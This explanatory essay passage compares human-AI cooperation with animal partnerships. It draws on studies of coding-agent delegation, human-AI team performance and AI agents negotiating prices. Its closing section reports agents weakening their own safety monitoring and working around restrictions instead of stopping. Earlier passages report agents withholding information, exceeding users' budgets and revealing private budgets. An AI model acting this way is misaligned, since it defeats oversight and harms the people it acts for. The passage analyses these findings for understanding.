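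Some agents also fail to help when they could. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes experiments in which agents were told to maximise the group's revenue, and sharing information neither helped nor hurt the agent that shared it. Several widely used models understood the task but withheld information anyway. A small bonus for sharing made these models more helpful, while models that had trouble with the task did better with step-by-step instructions. A honeyguide or a dolphin usually gets some food from helping, so its partner does not have to depend on goodwill.

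### How much people say to long-running agents

People who use coding agents give few instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes to more than 100.

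People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it. A guide dog and its handler divide the work in a similar way, and training lets them work together with few signals. A coding agent can also work with few signals because it has learned from a vast amount of code and can read the user's own files.

People who know more about the task can delegate more at once. In sessions where the user seemed to be a novice, each instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts.

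A short instruction often fails to convey what the person wants. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted the agent in 3.5–5.2% of turns, but they objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of their instructions. The agents stopped to ask for clarification less often than users interrupted them. Much of the communication therefore came after the agent had acted, when the user could see what the instruction hadn't conveyed.

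Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to single steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Most of the single actions were probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate does not prove that people were careless. But when people approve nearly every request, the agent learns very little about what they want. A plan lets them object before the work starts.

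Experienced users are less likely to approve every step but interrupt more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. The longest runs without human input lasted more than 40 minutes. These users appear to have switched from checking everything to watching for signs of trouble, as a blind person does by feeling a guide dog's harness. Most of these figures come from the company that sells the agent, and they cover programming, where people can quickly test whether something works. In work that is harder to check, people may have to say more or may find mistakes later.

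### Whether the person still adds anything

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve the result when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen it when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, and there were signs of gains in tasks that involved creating something.

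A weaker partner can do harm even if it is sometimes right. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person overrules 20 of the 100 answers. If the person has no idea which answers are wrong, on average 18 of the changes will spoil a right answer and two will correct a wrong one, leaving 74 right. To avoid lowering the score, at least half of the person's changes would have to correct the AI's mistakes, which are only a tenth of its answers.

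Most of the experiments used AI systems that are far out of date, and in many of them the person received a recommendation and made the final choice, which is a different role from directing a coding agent. In the Claude Code sessions, 15% of those with novice users ended in a success that Anthropic could verify, for example because the code passed its tests, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of other users.

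Knowing the subject therefore seems to make someone a better partner for the AI, but these figures do not show that the pair does better than the AI alone, because nobody gave the AI the same jobs to do alone. An AI model also judged both the users' expertise and the outcome from the same transcripts, so a smooth session could have made the user look more expert.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives more direct evidence that people still have something to add. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. These results come from one organisation's work, and newer models may soon do better.

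Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This matters for partner choice because the stronger partner has to recognise that the weaker one is useful. The coral trout could compare partners by their results, but an AI that judged human work by its similarity to its own could drop a useful partner and never discover the mistake.

People may also contribute at one stage of a job and not at another. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge led at first, as the honeyguide does on a hunt.

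The proof is good evidence that a person and an AI can achieve something extraordinary together, but it does not show how much the guidance mattered. Claude might have found the proof alone, or it might have spent months on approaches that Alpöge knew to avoid. To find out, someone would have to give the same model a comparable problem with and without an expert's guidance. Alpöge is also an unusually skilled mathematician, so this case is weak evidence of what most people could add.

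### When one side has the better negotiator

An AI that works for somebody else can be the stronger partner in a negotiation. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate the prices of cars, electronics and property. The buyer's agent had a budget and knew the retail price, while the seller's agent knew both the retail price and the wholesale cost. The researchers tried nine models in both roles and let each negotiation run for up to 30 rounds.

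The researchers then treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under all seven pairings of agents. The table shows how the results changed when one side had a weaker agent.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail price | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% more |
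| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2.1% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 7.6% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% less |

Weaker buyers paid up to 2% more, and weaker sellers received an average of 9.5% less. In the bargaining models, the split of the surplus depends on what each side could get elsewhere. Here those alternatives stayed the same and the price still changed, so negotiating skill can shift surplus from one side to the other.

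The last column understates what a weak seller loses, because it compares prices rather than profits. If a seller bought something for 80 and would normally sell it for 100, a 14% lower price would cut the profit from 20 to 6. The average payment was also about $1.4 million, so it mainly reflects the price of property.

Some buyer agents exceeded their users' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B did so 11.8% of the time and GPT-3.5 6.3% of the time, while most of the stronger models stayed below 3%. Other buyer agents told the seller their budget when asked, despite instructions to keep it private if possible, and then agreed to pay more than the retail price. Being able to talk exposed the weaker side to a mistake that a honeyguide cannot make, because the bird has no way to tell hunters how little wax it would accept.

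All nine models are now old, but the gap between strong and weak agents has also appeared with newer models trading real goods. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. AI agents then did all the bargaining for them without consulting them. The researchers ran four versions of the market at once. In two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

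For the same item, an Opus seller got an average of $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid an average of $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices.

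The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for deals made by Opus. Participants also ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had acted for them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If they had no real preference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

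These employees were volunteers with little at stake, and they may have cared more about what they got than about a few dollars. But they could compare several sets of results, which someone using one agent in a real market usually could not do. Partner choice protects the weaker side only if that side can tell that another partner would do better, because a person who thinks a deal was fair has no reason to switch to a better agent.

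People can also be the ones who don't cooperate. In their review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. They describe a 2019 experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Participants played with either a person or a bot, and the researchers sometimes misinformed them about which. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when the partners were told they were playing with a bot. People who will not cooperate with a machine reduce the gains for both sides, and would also give an AI that could choose its partners a reason to avoid them.

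### Where fluent language fails to prevent mistakes

In October 2026, OpenAI said some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The same month, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

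Mistakes between species are usually about what a movement or sound means, as when a fisher casts too late after a dolphin's dive or a handler takes an ordinary sniff for an alert. The AI agents understood their instructions well enough to continue the task, but their errors concerned what they were allowed to do. Some of these errors may not have been misunderstandings, since an agent that works around a restriction has usually detected it.

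People leave most limits unsaid because they expect a human colleague to know them. Someone who asks a colleague to fix a program does not add "leave the security system running". People can easily assume that a fluent agent shares this background knowledge, but they are less likely to assume it of an animal they work with. In Myers's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, Hao Zhu, who worked on CooperBench, says that agents talk like humans but have "a lot to learn about how language works in a social context".

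The agents can also do more before anyone notices a mistake. A fisher who misreads a dolphin wastes one cast and sees the empty net within a minute, while a coding agent may take dozens of actions before the user looks. A guide dog's refusal warns the handler, but an agent that finds another way to finish the job gives no such warning.

Describing the rules in words helps, as it did in Hanabi, but it works best when the description covers the situations that will arise and the partner has a reason to follow the rules. It also helps if each side can check what the other has done. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents send each other the exact code they have agreed on, so that each can test the other's promise.

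Du and colleagues measured how much enforcing rules helps new agents on a software project. The agents' code passed 25.4% of the tests when they had no rules from earlier teams, 34.6% when they could read the rules, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. The added gain from enforcement is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points. People can enforce rules on an AI this way only while they control the software it runs on.
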